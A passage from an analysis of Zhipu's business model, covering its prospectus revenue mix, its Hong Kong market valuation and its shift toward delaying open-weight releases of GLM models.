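Zhipu's older accounts suggest a further reason. The prospectus for its January 2026 share sale in Hong Kong shows 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $44 million) and a loss of almost 3 billion yuan. About 85% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, not from selling tokens. For that business, a free download works as a trial. A bank can test the model on its own servers and then pay Zhipu to adapt and maintain it. These figures predate the GLM-5 series and the price rises,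 so the revenue mix may have changed a lot.

On 22 June, soon after the release of GLM-5.2, Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), according to a headline linked from 许's article. At that valuation, Zhipu could raise $1 billion by issuing new shares worth less than 1% of the company. A full year of Flash traffic on OpenRouter would bring in at most a fifteenth of that amount at list prices. If a popular free model keeps investors interested, it can therefore pay for itself without earning much from hosting. This is an inference from the figures, and Zhipu has not given it as a reason.

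This strategy depends on investors staying patient. DeepSeek's complaint about scarce computing power and cash flow could also apply to Zhipu, which has to pay for chips while other companies sell its model. If Zhipu's share price fell, raising capital would become more expensive just when the company needed it.

Zhipu already shows signs of becoming more selective about releasing weights. It first sold GLM-5.3 only through its own services and published the weights later, under a licence that restricts the largest hosts. It delayed the weights because of cybersecurity, but a delay also gives it some weeks without competition from other hosts. Zhipu could delay the weights of future models for commercial reasons and still publish the smaller ones at once. Buyers who count on cheap outside hosting would then have to wait for the best models, though they could keep using those already released.
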